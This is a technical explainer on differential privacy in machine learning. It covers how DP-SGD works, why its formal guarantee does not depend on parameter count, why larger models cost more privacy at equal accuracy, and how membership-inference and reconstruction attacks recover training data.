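# Model size and training-data privacy: why formal guarantees weaken for large models, and whether small models resist reconstruction

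## What does a formal privacy guarantee promise, and what does a reconstruction attack recover?

A trained machine-learning model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the model does well on a set of example records. These numbers can carry traces of the records. Someone who obtains a model trained on hospital files might work out that a particular patient's file was among them or, in the worst case, rebuild part of the file. The main mathematical defence is differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006 with databases in mind. In model training, it means adding enough random noise during the process to provably limit how much the finished model can depend on any single record.

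One claim about this defence is that its guarantee weakens as models gain parameters. Another is that small models resist reconstruction of their training data even where the guarantee is weak or missing. Whether either claim holds depends a good deal on what the theorem covers and what an attacker recovers.

### Neighbouring datasets and the privacy budget

The definition compares two runs of the same algorithm on neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, lists the usual variants. One dataset may contain a record that the other lacks (add-or-remove), or one record may be swapped for another (replace-one). A swap amounts to a removal plus an addition, so at equal ε the replace-one guarantee is roughly twice as strong. Two published ε values are therefore hard to compare without knowing which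 variant each developer used.

A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a trained model, the outcome is the full set of weights, and the inequality limits how much more likely any particular set becomes because one record was in the data. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy. If both are zero, the data have no influence and the model is useless. The δ term allows for failure, since an algorithm could satisfy the definition and still reveal a record outright with probability δ. Over n records, that would expose δn records on average, so Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a δ far below 1/n. The Gaussian noise used in most private training does not fail this abruptly, because however small a positive δ one chooses,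 the guarantee still holds with some larger ε.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If one person contributed twenty training examples, a budget of ε = 2 per example becomes ε = 40 for the person.

To see what a given ε lets an attacker infer, suppose the attacker wants to know whether one particular record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the attacker's odds by a ratio: the probability of this model with the record, over its probability without. With δ = 0, DP caps that ratio at e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the resulting limit for any starting belief, and *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) works it out from even odds as 73.1% at ε = 1, 99.33% at ε = 5 and 99.995% at ε = 10. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

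| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest factor on the attacker's odds (e^ε) | 2.7 | 2,981 |
| Final belief, starting from 50% | at most 73.1% | at most 99.97% |
| Final belief, starting from 1% | at most 2.7% | at most 96.8% |

At ε = 1, a model gives an attacker only weak evidence that a record was in its training data, but at ε = 8 the bound permits near certainty, even if the attacker initially put the chance at 1%. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) expresses the same limit in error rates. The share of members that an attacker correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the share of non-members wrongly identified as members. An attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can therefore identify at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1, while at ε = 8 the bound puts practically no limit on that share.

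These are limits for the worst algorithm that fits the stated budget, and real training usually does better. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) computed exact limits from the settings of a published training run with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Those two numbers alone guarantee only that an attacker who wrongly accuses 10% of non-members catches at most 99.95% of members. The exact analysis lowers that limit to 61%. According to the paper's conversion table, Gaussian noise tuned to ε = 1 at the same δ would lower it to about 16%, compared with 10% for blind guessing. The table also shows why ε values at different δ are not directly comparable, since Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ protects slightly better than with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

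### One step of private training

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Ordinary SGD computes a gradient for each record in a batch. The gradient is a vector with one number per parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the model's error on that record fastest. SGD then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise. Ponomareva and colleagues describe one step as follows.

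1. Draw a random batch. Each of the n records enters independently with probability q, so the batch holds B = qn records on average.
2. Compute the gradient for each record separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping norm. With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
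5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the weights.

Clipping makes a formal privacy guarantee possible. Without it, a gradient can be arbitrarily long, so one record could exceed any fixed amount of noise. Clipping limits each record's gradient to length C, so adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC, which is σ times the largest possible change, so σ alone determines how well the noise in a full-batch step hides a record.

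Dividing by B leaves noise with standard deviation σC/B on each coordinate. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) set C to 1 and call this the noise-batch ratio. They treat it as a better guide than σ to how well the model will learn, while σ governs the privacy. Larger batches are therefore attractive because they reduce the noise, although they also make each record take part in training more often.

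### Adding up the steps

A training run has hundreds or thousands of such steps, and each leaks a little. Summing the ε and δ of every step gives a valid total, but a wasteful one. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a measure that adds up more tightly, zero-concentrated DP or zCDP. It starts from the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed outcome under D and its probability under D′. Under pure ε-DP that loss can never exceed ε. Under zCDP with budget ρ it may, but its tail can be no heavier than that of a Gaussian variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so large losses quickly become very unlikely. Formally, for every α > 1,

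D_α(A(D) ‖ A(D′)) ≤ ρα,

where D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie.

If one record can change a quantity by at most Δ, then releasing it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s satisfies ρ-zCDP with ρ = Δ²/(2s²). *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) states this for vectors, with Δ as the Euclidean length of the change. In a DP-SGD step on the full dataset, Δ is C and s is σC, which gives ρ = 1/(2σ²), the formula in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025). The ρ values of successive steps add, so the total for T steps is T/(2σ²). Bun and Steinke proved that ρ-zCDP implies the more familiar (ε, δ)-DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), for any δ above zero.

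If σ = 10, δ = 10⁻⁵ and each step uses the whole dataset, one step gives ρ = 0.005, or ε ≈ 0.48. A hundred steps give ρ = 0.5, or ε ≈ 5.3. Adding up the ε values of those hundred steps instead would give about 48, with a δ a hundred times larger. Two hundred steps give ε ≈ 7.8.

Random batches improve privacy further, because a record left out of a step leaks nothing in that step. The simple formula no longer applies, so developers compute the total ε with programs called privacy accountants, which take δ, the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps as inputs. The run that Gomez and colleagues analysed trained an image classifier to 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small colour pictures for training. With σ = 9.4, a sampling rate of about 0.33 and 2,000 steps, its ε was 8. If every step had used all the pictures, ε would have been about 34 by the simple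 formula.

### When a model counts as small

Let p be the number of trained parameters, n the number of training records and d the number of values in one record. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 3,072. (The literature does not agree on letters. McKenna and colleagues write M for the parameters and N for the records, and Gomez and colleagues use p for the sampling probability.)

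Whether a model is "small" or "large" here depends on how its number of parameters, p, compares with the number of training records, n, or with dn, where d is the number of values in each record. A model with more parameters than records is over-parameterised, and Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, recall the classical result that this is enough to fit the label of every training record. They put the threshold for recovering the records themselves much higher, near p = dn. A rough count makes both thresholds plausible, since n records have n labels but contain dn values.

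An image classifier with 55,000 parameters is tiny by current standards. If a developer trains it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, it has slightly more parameters than records, but about 2,800 times fewer than dn, the 153.6 million values in those pictures. If the developer trains the same network on ten pictures, dn is only 30,720, and the network is large by both measures.

Language models can look small by the same measure. McKenna and colleagues trained models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. Compared with a dataset of 100 million text sequences, the smallest model has far fewer parameters than there are sequences, and the largest has about eight per sequence. Each sequence holds 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token counts as one value, dn is about 51 billion, and even the largest model's parameter count is under 2% of that.

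### What attackers want and what they hold

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. A reconstruction attack tries to recover the content of a record the attacker doesn't have. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of reconstruction attacks on image models, call the first a decision problem and the second a search problem. Both can do harm, and Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) give an example of each in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. Membership in a health dataset may reveal that someone had treatment. When people share pictures privately on a social network, everyone may know who the members are, but the pictures are secret.

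An attacker who can reconstruct records accurately can also infer membership, by rebuilding the unknown record and picking whichever of two candidates is closer to the reconstruction. So a guarantee strong enough to stop membership inference by a well-informed attacker also stops accurate reconstruction. But a privacy budget too loose to hide one bit can still protect a whole image, a property that Balle and colleagues formalise as reconstruction robustness. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that a ρ-zCDP algorithm reveals at most ρ nats (about 1.44ρ bits) about one record, which partly explains this protection.

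Researchers define reconstruction differently. Balle and colleagues use the term for recovering a single record, while Wen and colleagues use it for recovering the entire training set. The survey also reports a criticism of model inversion, an older technique in which the attacker adjusts an image until the model confidently assigns it to some class. Critics say this produces a typical example of the class rather than an actual training record, so a convincing face may not match any real photograph.

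Extracting text by prompting is a different kind of attack. A language model produces text, so an attacker can supply the beginning of a document and see whether the model continues with, say, a credit card number from its training data. The attacker can also sample from the model many times and compare the samples with the training data, as one team did with OpenAI's GPT-2. Neither method works on an image classifier, which outputs only scores for its labels. To recover a training image from a classifier, the attacker has to work backwards from the scores or the weights, and a high extraction rate for a language model is poor evidence of how easy that is.

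Results also vary with what the attacker holds:

- **Query access.** The attacker sends inputs and sees predictions, as customers of an online service do.
- **The final weights.** Developers often publish these, and a determined attacker may pull them out of a device or an app.
- **Every intermediate update.** This can happen in federated learning, where partly trained models travel to users' devices and back.
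- **All the other records.** Balle and colleagues call this attacker an informed adversary. It knows the training algorithm, the final weights and every training record except the target.

The usual proof for DP-SGD covers all of these. It assumes the attacker sees the whole sequence of noisy gradients and knows every record except the target. The final weights and predictions are also protected, because further computation on a private output cannot undo the guarantee. The noise is essential because, if training had no randomness, an informed adversary could train one model with each candidate record and see which one matched the released model.

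Wen and colleagues leave the informed adversary out of their benchmark because they consider the scenario too far from common settings. Balle and colleagues also call this attacker unrealistic, but they use it because a defence that withstands it also withstands weaker attackers. When an informed adversary succeeds, however, an attacker who lacks the other n − 1 records might still fail.

### A theorem and a failed attack

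A DP theorem holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attacker, including attackers with unlimited computing power and methods nobody has invented yet. A failed attack shows only that one method did not work on one model. Ponomareva and colleagues describe DP as giving an upper bound on leakage and attacks as giving a lower bound. A better attack can raise the lower bound.

Privacy auditing measures the gap between the formal guarantee and what attacks achieve in practice. As *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes it, the auditor fixes a pair of inputs, possibly contrived ones, estimates how often certain outcomes occur under each, and derives the smallest ε consistent with those estimates. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, audits come close to the theoretical ε for the Gaussian mechanism when the auditor sees the intermediate updates. When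 the auditor sees only the final model's predictions, a wide gap remains. This may be because the theorem accounts for information that such an attacker never receives, or because the attacks are still too weak, and the gap alone doesn't show which.

As a rule of thumb, they regard ε up to 1 as a strong guarantee and ε up to 10 as a reasonable one. Above 10, they advise developers to provide further evidence, such as audits, before relying on the model to keep its data private. Even a small ε is reliable only to the extent that training matches the assumptions of the proof. They note that many papers computed ε for independently sampled batches when the software had shuffled the data into batches of fixed size. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US standards institute NIST, warn of a range of such "privacy hazards"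 that arise when the mathematics is put into practice.

The claim that guarantees weaken with size can therefore mean at least two things. The theorem's protection might itself be weaker, with the same noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps producing a larger ε when p is larger. Or ε might stay the same while the noise reduces the model's accuracy more, because it falls on more coordinates, so that a developer who insists on a given accuracy has to accept a larger ε.

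The claim that small models resist reconstruction regardless of formal guarantees is about observed protection, and testing it requires specifying the attacker and defining "small". The claim is false without such limits, because Balle and colleagues reconstructed recognisable CIFAR-10 images from a classifier with 55,000 parameters, using an attacker who knew every other training record.

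## Does the privacy guarantee itself depend on the number of parameters?

With DP-SGD, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If a developer keeps the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps the same, a network with 55,000 parameters and one with 778 million get the same ε. The CIFAR-10 run that Gomez and colleagues analysed would have had ε = 8 with a network of any size. This is because clipping limits the length of each record's gradient, and the guarantee from Gaussian noise depends on that length, not on the number of dimensions. Without clipping, gradients can grow as the network gets wider, which can weaken the guarantee.

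### Why the parameter count cancels

An informed adversary who sees one full-batch step can subtract the other records' clipped gradients from the noisy sum. The remainder is either noise alone or noise plus the target's clipped gradient, which has p coordinates and length at most C.

A larger p gives the attacker more coordinates to examine, but each one carries less evidence. Suppose the target's gradient has length C and spreads evenly over a million coordinates. Each coordinate then has a signal of C/1,000 and noise with standard deviation σC. Pooling all million coordinates improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of a million, or 1,000, which exactly offsets the smaller signal in each. Under zCDP, each coordinate adds (C/√p)²/(2σ²C²) = 1/(2pσ²) to the privacy loss bound. All p together add 1/(2σ²), the same as if the whole gradient lay on a single coordinate.

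In *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019) proved the general version, which covers random batches. Their argument goes as follows.

1. Fix which of the other records enter the batch. If the target is not in the dataset, the noisy sum follows a Gaussian centred on the sum of those records' gradients. If it is, then with probability q the centre moves by the target's clipped gradient, and otherwise it stays put.
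2. Subtract the shared centre from both distributions. This makes them no easier or harder to tell apart.
3. Rotate the axes so that the target's gradient lies along the first one. The noise has the same spread in every direction, so the rotation leaves it unchanged.
4. Drop the other p − 1 coordinates, which hold identical noise in both cases.

After division by C, the two distributions to compare are N(0, σ²) and the mixture (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²), where N(a, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean a and variance σ². Both are distributions of a single number, and neither depends on p or C. For σ of at least 4, q below 1/5 and orders α that are not too large, Mironov and colleagues bound the Rényi divergence of a step by 2q²α/σ². Halving the sampling rate q therefore cuts the privacy loss of a step to about a quarter, whatever the size of the model.

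The same one-dimensional comparison gives an upper limit on how many bits a training run can reveal about a record's content. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) compute such a limit from the sampling rates and noise multipliers alone. They note that using the structure of a particular model's gradients could tighten the limit, but it would then no longer hold for every architecture.

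The cancellation has a condition that is easy to miss: C must limit the whole gradient. Some developers clip each layer separately. If a network has k layers and each layer's part of the gradient may have length C, the whole gradient can have length C√k. With the same noise on each coordinate, ρ is then k times larger, so a deeper network gets a weaker guarantee unless the developer lowers the limits or adds noise. A developer may also train a larger model for more steps, which raises ε, but the extra steps are the cause and a small model trained for as long would have the same ε. (The noise may still hurt a larger model's accuracy more, which is a separate cost.)

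### Laplace noise and the square root of p

The cancellation also depends on the kind of noise. The original mechanism for differential privacy used Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with the absolute value of the noise. If a record shifts one coordinate by Δᵢ and the noise has scale b, the privacy loss on that coordinate is at most |Δᵢ|/b. When the noise is independent across coordinates, these losses add up. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) contains a general theorem of this kind, which reduces the privacy of a many-dimensional mechanism to a composition of one-dimensional ones.

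For Laplace noise the total is ε = (|Δ₁| + … + |Δₚ|)/b, with δ = 0. Clipping the gradient to a Euclidean length of C still lets this sum of absolute values grow with the number of parameters, p. If the gradient is spread evenly, each coordinate has size C/√p and the sum is C√p. That is about 235C for 55,000 parameters and 27,900C for 778 million, so the larger model needs about 119 times as much noise on every coordinate for the same ε. The developer could clip the sum of absolute values to C instead, and ε would not depend on p. But an evenly spread gradient would then shrink to a Euclidean length of C/√p, so the noise would obscure more of it as the model grew.

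Most of this penalty comes from requiring δ = 0. Bun and Steinke proved that ε-DP implies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. Applied to each coordinate separately, their result gives ρᵢ = Δᵢ²/(2b²), and these values sum to at most C²/(2b²). So even Laplace noise has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the parameter count p, provided the developer accepts a small δ. Gaussian noise always requires a positive δ, because it has no finite ε at δ = 0.

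### What happens without clipping

Developers can also limit gradients without clipping them. In *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) build networks from layers with a known Lipschitz constant, which is the most a layer's output can change per unit change in its input or weights. The maximum gradient length can be calculated in advance from these constants. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) derives a similar maximum from the sizes of the current weights and the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Using those sizes doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, since the weights already come from earlier private steps. With either method, the developer can fix ε by scaling the noise to the maximum. Because the maximum depends on the network, a different architecture may need more noise.

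Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters*, went further and removed the clipping limit. They argue that clipping gives every network the same sensitivity and so hides any effect of width or depth. To reveal that effect, they hold the noise fixed and let gradient length vary with the network.

Their training method is Langevin diffusion, the continuous-time limit of noisy gradient descent. In each short interval η, the weights move by η times the negative gradient of the average loss, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s√(2η) on every coordinate. Shrinking η towards zero gives the diffusion. (The paper writes σ for s, but without a clipping norm it is a noise level and not a multiplier.) Ye and colleagues measure leakage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the runs on two neighbouring datasets, D and D′. This is the average of the privacy loss. Their central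 formula is

KL = (1/(2s²)) · ∫₀ᵀ E‖∇L(Wₜ; D) − ∇L(Wₜ; D′)‖² dt,

where Wₜ is the vector of weights at time t, L is the average loss and T is the running time. (With the noise as defined, the factor should be 1/(4s²). The printed formula overstates the leakage twofold, which is harmless in an upper bound and does not affect comparisons between networks.)

At every moment, the two datasets give slightly different gradients at the same weights, and the squared norm of the difference adds to the leakage. Since the datasets differ in one record, this difference is 1/n times the difference between two single-record gradients. In DP-SGD, clipping caps the equivalent quantity, and the KL divergence of a full-batch step is at most 1/(2σ²). The diffusion has no such cap, so its leakage depends on the norms of the network's gradients.

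Wider networks tend to have longer gradients. In the last layer, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the output of the hidden unit that feeds it. Under He initialisation, a common rule for choosing random starting weights, the size of a typical unit's output doesn't depend on the number of units, so doubling the number of units doubles the number of similarly sized terms in the squared length of that layer's gradient.

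### Width, depth and starting weights

To get exact formulas, Ye and colleagues turn to linearised networks. A linearised network replaces the real one with its first-order approximation around the starting weights, which keeps the derivatives of its outputs constant during training. For these networks they prove

KL ≤ 2GT/(n²s²),

where G (the paper's B) bounds the expected squared length of a gradient. It depends on the data dimension d, the number of classes o, the width m, the number of layers L and the variance of the starting weights. Four standard initialisations set that variance differently. LeCun uses one divided by the number of inputs to a layer, and He uses twice that. Xavier uses two divided by the sum of inputs and outputs. The NTK scheme, which takes its name from the neural tangent kernel, uses two divided by the number of outputs in every layer but the last.

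The table gives the paper's formulas and evaluates them for a two-class problem on 32 by 32 colour pictures, so d = 3,072 and o = 2.

| Initialisation | G | 10 layers, width 1,024 | 10 layers, width 2,048 | 20 layers, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | o[m(L−1) + d] / 2^(L−1) | 48 | 84 | 0.09 |
| Xavier | od[L−1 + (d+o)/(2m)] / [2^(L−3)(1 + d/m)(1 + o/m)] | 126 | 187 | 0.24 |
| He | o[m(L−1) + d] | 24,576 | 43,008 | 45,056 |
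| NTK | d[m(L−1)/2 + o] | 14.2 million | 28.3 million | 29.9 million |

G increases with width in every row. The growth is linear under LeCun, He and NTK, where doubling the width of the ten-layer network multiplies G by 1.75, 1.75 and 2 respectively. It levels off under Xavier, and G for this network cannot exceed 432. The number of parameters, p, grows faster than G even when G grows linearly, because most weights in a deep network connect one hidden layer to the next, and their number rises with the square of the width. Doubling the width here raises p from 11.5 million to 39.8 million, a factor of about 3.5. In wide, deep networks of this kind, the bound grows roughly as √p.

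Depth has opposite effects under different initialisations. Going from ten layers to twenty cuts G more than 500-fold under LeCun and Xavier and roughly doubles it under He and NTK. The hidden units in these networks output zero for about half their inputs, which halves the average squared signal at each layer. He initialisation doubles the variance to make up for this. LeCun doesn't, nor does Xavier between layers of equal width, so the signal and the gradients shrink with each layer. Two networks with the same p can therefore have very different bounds.

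These comparisons hold the noise and running time fixed. Ye and colleagues also study the training loss when the KL budget is fixed and the noise and running time vary. For linearised networks with a single output and layers at least about as wide as n, their bound on excess risk does not depend on width under any of the four initialisations. A wider network has larger gradients but also has a good solution closer to its starting weights, and these two effects cancel. Depth improves the bound under LeCun and Xavier initialisation, with a running time that increases as the gradients shrink.

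The bound is looser for ordinary, non-linear networks because it gains a term that grows exponentially with running time, multiplied by an expression containing the number of independent directions that the gradients span during training. In the worst case that number is p. Ye and colleagues leave open the possibility that the gradients stay within a few directions, in which case the number could be far smaller and independent of p.

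They tested real networks on the car and aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, using noisy gradient descent for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). They estimated the KL integral from measured gradients, averaged it over six runs and took the worst case over neighbouring datasets made by removing one training picture or adding one test picture. In ten-layer networks, greater width increased leakage under every initialisation they tried. After 20 epochs, leakage under LeCun and Xavier rose with depth up to about eight layers and then fell, while under He it kept rising. After 50 epochs, more layers meant more leakage under all the initialisations. The large benefit of depth in the table is therefore unlikely to survive long training of a real network.

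The values in the table are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a wider network leaks more. The experiments are better evidence because they estimate the divergence itself. But that divergence includes everything an attacker could learn from seeing the weights at every training step. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, showed that adding up the leakage over all steps overestimates it when the intermediate weights stay private.

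A KL bound is also a much weaker guarantee than (ε, δ)-DP. It limits only the average privacy loss, so rare but very large losses can go unnoticed. An outcome with a privacy loss of 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 runs adds only 0.1 to the average. Ye and colleagues' conversion turns a KL divergence of 0.02 into ε = 0 with δ = 0.1. This does limit membership inference, since the share of members an attacker correctly identifies can exceed the share of non-members it mistakes for members by at most ten percentage points. But reaching δ = 10⁻⁵ by the same conversion would take a KL divergence of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The results on width therefore do not give a rule for how ε grows with p.

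### A noise floor set by the number of updates

There is another limit on DP-SGD that could look like a penalty for large models. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, study the common practice of shuffling the data and cutting it into M batches, so that each record takes part in exactly one update per epoch. They prove that after one epoch, at least one of two things must hold. Either

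σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or a worst-case attacker can identify members with a gap of at least ½(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)) between the rate of correct detections and the rate of false alarms. (The paper states the second condition as a geometric distance, κ, which is this gap divided by √2.)

The proof uses a simple attack. For every update, the attacker subtracts the known gradients of the other records, measures what remains along the direction of the target's gradient and divides by σC. This gives M numbers, one per update. All are standard Gaussian noise if the target was absent, but one is higher by 1/σ if the target was present and its gradient reached the clipping norm. The attacker looks only at the largest number. The largest of M pure-noise values averages at most √(2 ln M), so if 1/σ is greater than that, the shifted value tends to exceed the noise. With 5,000 updates and σ just below the floor,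 an attacker using a threshold of 1/σ raises a false alarm at most 10% of the time and detects the target at least half the time.

The parameter count disappears when the attacker measures along one direction, as it does in the proof by Mironov and colleagues. The floor still depends on M, the number of updates per epoch, but only weakly. At a batch size of 256, ImageNet-1k, with about 1.3 million images, gives around 5,000 updates per epoch and a floor of 0.24. LAION-5B, with about 5.8 billion image-caption pairs, gives 23 million updates and a floor of 0.17. In the paper's experiments with batches of 128, a text classifier with 136 million parameters had a slightly lower floor (0.27) than the much smaller image network ResNet-18 (0.29), because its dataset provided 937 updates per epoch instead of 390.

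Ertan and van Dijk show that sampling batches independently leaves the floor on σ unchanged, although the gap that an attacker is sure to achieve below that floor is only about 63% of the gap under shuffling.

Keeping σ at or above the floor is necessary for strong privacy but far from sufficient. The theorem implies only that ε must be about 1 or more when σ is below the floor. Privacy accountants give much larger values. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and σ exactly at the floor, ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25. Getting ε below 10 in that setting therefore takes more noise than the theorem requires. The run that Gomez and colleagues analysed used σ = 9.4, more than thirty times the 0.29 floor, though with far larger batches.

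Even noise at the floor can greatly reduce accuracy. After 25 epochs with batches of 128, ResNet-18 reached 43.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.2% without clipping or noise. Part of that loss may come from the set-up, because Ertan and van Dijk chose the optimiser settings for noiseless training and tuned only the clipping norm for the noisy runs. With batches of 512, the same network reached 61.9% because each update averaged the noise over four times as many records, even though the smaller number of updates raised the floor to 0.33.

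## Why does the same accuracy cost more privacy in a larger model?

DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate of the gradient, so a larger model receives more total noise at the same ε. Clipping limits the gradient's length, so the gradient does not grow to match the noise. To train the larger model as accurately, a developer must collect more data or lower the noise multiplier σ, which raises ε.

### How long the noise vector gets

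Dividing by the batch size B gives the noise on each coordinate a standard deviation of σC/B. Variances add across the p coordinates, so the noise vector has length about σC√p/B. The average of the clipped gradients has length at most C. With σ = 1, C = 1 and a batch of 1,000, the noise length is about 0.1 for a model with 10,000 parameters, 1 for a million and 32 for a billion.

Zhang and Xie (2026), in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, give a test of when a parameter is worth training. Freezing a parameter loses its part of the gradient but removes (σC/B)² from the squared noise. In a single step, training the parameter brings the update closer to the true gradient only if the gradient's magnitude on that coordinate is larger than σC/B, which is 0.001 in the example. A gradient of length 1 has a magnitude of 0.001 on each coordinate when it is spread evenly over a million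 coordinates, but only about 0.00003 when it is spread over a billion.

Training can still work when the noise is longer than the gradient. In many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so almost all of the noise moves the weights perpendicular to the gradient. The noise along the gradient has a standard deviation of 0.001 whatever the size of the model. With a small learning rate, the perpendicular movements from successive steps also partly cancel. The remaining noise does not raise the loss if the loss is flat in those directions, which is one way a large model can stay accurate despite the added noise. If the loss curves upwards equally in every direction, the noise raises it in proportion to the squared length of the noise, and therefore to p.

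In real networks, the loss seems to rise in many directions. In *Inference and Interference*, Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) moved the weights of a trained CIFAR-10 model in 100 random directions, and the loss rose rapidly each time. They also trained networks with ordinary SGD for some epochs and then switched to DP-SGD, and the loss went back up to about the level of networks trained with DP-SGD from the start. Their DP-SGD runs used σ = 0.55, C = 1 and batches of 1,024, which gives a noise length of about 0.12 for their small network of roughly 50,000 parameters and 1.8 for ResNet-18, which has 11 million.

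However, clipping was a bigger problem than noise alone in these experiments. Ordinary SGD tolerated the noise required for a guarantee of ε = 1, but clipping to the level used for that guarantee significantly reduced test accuracy. Watson and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can recover from the noise as long as its gradients are not clipped. This fits the comparison of lengths, since clipping often leaves a gradient too short to pull the weights back. The team found that both effects were stronger in larger networks.

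### The budget for a fixed amount of noise

How much privacy does a larger model cost if the developer refuses to accept more noise? Suppose that training takes T steps on the full dataset and that the noise vector must have length α in every step. (This α is a length and has nothing to do with the order of a Rényi divergence.) The batch is now all n records, so the requirement is σC√p/n = α, or

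σ = αn/(C√p).

The zCDP budget for T full-batch steps is T/(2σ²), which becomes

ρ = TpC²/(2n²α²).

The budget grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The table applies the formula to 100,000 records with C = 1, α = 0.1 and 1,000 steps. The last column uses Bun and Steinke's conversion with δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Parameters (p) | Noise multiplier (σ) | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 100 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
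| 10⁶ | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| 10⁹ | 0.32 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

The smallest model gets a reasonable guarantee. For the largest, the theorem offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, but whether ρ = 5,000 still protects a record's content depends on how much information the record holds.

More data can make up for more parameters, because ρ depends on p/n². A model with a hundred times as many parameters needs ten times as many records for the same privacy budget. To keep ρ at 0.05, the developer would need a million records for a million parameters and about 32 million records for a billion parameters.

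Random batches do not remove this dependence. With batches of B records, a noise length of α requires σ = αB/(C√p). Mironov and colleagues' bound makes the privacy loss of a step proportional to q²/σ², where the sampling rate q is B/n. Substituting this σ makes B cancel, and the total is again proportional to TpC²/(n²α²), with a constant four times that of the full-batch formula. (The bound applies only when σ is fairly large and q fairly small.)

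### Tracing a record through an average

These calculations apply to DP-SGD. A better algorithm might avoid adding noise to all p coordinates, but for some problems no such algorithm exists, because an attacker can collect a little evidence from every number the algorithm releases.

The simplest case is an average. Suppose n people each have a record of p attributes, where each attribute is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A curator publishes the average of each attribute over the n people. The published list is in effect a model with p parameters, and the data dimension d is also p. An attacker who holds one person's record multiplies each entry by the published average for that attribute and adds up the p products.

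If the person is not in the data, each product has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, so the total has mean zero and standard deviation √(p/n). If the person is in the data, their own entry pulled each average towards itself by 1/n. Each product is then higher by 1/n on average, and the total by p/n. The scores of members and non-members are therefore

(p/n) / √(p/n) = √(p/n)

standard deviations apart.

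With 1,000 people and 10 attributes, the separation is 0.1. An attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate identifies about 1.3% of members, hardly better than guessing. With 10,000 attributes, the separation is 3.2 and the attacker identifies about 80%. With a million, the separation is 32 and the attacker identifies practically every member. The separation grows because the attacker combines the small amount of evidence that each average reveals about a person.

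Real attributes are rarely balanced, so the attacker also needs a rough idea of the population's averages. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of the attack that estimates these averages from about n reference records and needs p to be only somewhat larger than n. In 2008, Homer and colleagues used an attack of this type to show that someone with a person's DNA could tell from published gene-variant frequencies whether that person belonged to a group of patients with a particular disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by restricting access to such statistics in the studies they fund.

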